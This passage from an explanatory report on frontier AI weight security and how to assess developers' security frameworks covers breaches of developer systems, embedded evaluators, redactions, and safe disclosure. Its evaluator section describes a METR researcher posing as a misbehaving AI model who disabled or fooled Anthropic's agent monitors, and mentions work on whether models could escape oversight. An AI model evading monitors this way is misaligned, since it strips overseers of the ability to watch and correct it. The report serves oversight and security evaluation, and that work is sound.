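Similar routes have worked elsewhere. In July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reported that they also gained access to an employee's ChatGPT account along the way, and that OpenAI paid them $6,500. In March, Anthropic left unpublished drafts open to the public in an outside publishing tool, which the company blamed on human error, according to Fortune (2026). These cases suggest that leading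 developers' ordinary office systems are fairly easy to get into, but they don't show how well the weights are separated from those systems.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access to its systems but is employed by someone else. The evaluator's findings should be the strongest of the seven kinds of evidence, because the evaluator can check how controls work in practice without having to rely on documents the company selected.

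Early in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. METR (2026) reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. If the monitors had covered those notes, as they might cover a model's reasoning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

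The exercise found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses in the monitoring only in the unredacted version of its August report, partly so that future models wouldn't learn about them from their training data.

Anthropic committed in September to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with them. OpenAI has people from Apollo Research doing similar work. So far, the evaluators' published work has been about whether models could escape oversight. An evaluator with the same access could look into Habryka's question by checking who can reach the machines at each cloud provider, although Anthropic would probably need the providers' permission.

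An outside evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill. A developer that can end the evaluator's access, or veto what the evaluator publishes, can still control what other outsiders learn. An evaluator who has spent months working alongside the staff may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

### How much can a company safely publish?

Developers have good reasons to keep some security details secret. An attacker could use a list of exceptions to a security control to choose where to start, and could search a named supplier's software for flaws. But secrecy can also hide poor security and spare the company embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell from a redaction why it was made.

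Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text from an earlier risk report if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The second reason is more worrying for security, because evidence of a serious weakness is usually commercially sensitive. Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

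METR has since gone further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but not the company's judgment of its own redactions. A similar statement about the six missing caveats in Anthropic's August report would be very useful.

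Companies could also publish more themselves. Outsiders mainly need to know how strong a defence is, and the details that help attackers most are about how to get past it. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, published this summary: "In March, ten outside testers spent six weeks trying to copy Heron's weights, starting with one engineer's login. They didn't obtain a usable copy. They found four serious flaws, and we fixed the last of them 20 days later." Outsiders would learn who attacked, what access they started with and how far they got, but an attacker would learn almost nothing. If the testers had succeeded, the developer could fix the flaws before publishing.

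Some numbers are also fairly safe to publish. Heron's developer could say how many people can access the weights, how many of them work for other companies, and how many exceptions to its controls remain. Limits on outgoing data need more care, because a thief who knows what level sets off an alarm can stay just below it. This isn't a problem if the limit is a hard physical cap, since knowing the cap doesn't help a thief get past it.

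Publishing a definition barely weakens security. For example, Anthropic could say whether a Google technician counts as an insider without revealing how an attacker could gain insider access.

### Questions to ask about any framework

1. **Which attackers must the security stop?** Look for a named class, and for states, how determined an operation it covers.
2. **Who counts as an insider?** Check whether the promise covers engineers with access to the weights, contractors and the cloud provider's staff.
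3. **What does it protect?** It may cover only finished weights, and leave out unfinished copies, algorithmic secrets or the integrity of training.
4. **When must the protection be in place?** Check whether it starts before the developer tests the model or only after a worrying result.
5. **What happens if the developer falls short?** See whether it must stop, may continue, or only has to explain itself, and who decides.
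6. **Who outside the company has checked?** Find out whether they tried to steal the weights or only read documents, and whether they can publish a critical result.
7. **What is missing from the public version?** Look for a statement by someone independent who has read the redacted text.
8. **How easily can the developer change the promise?** Compare the current version with the previous one, especially if a new model was about to reach a threshold.
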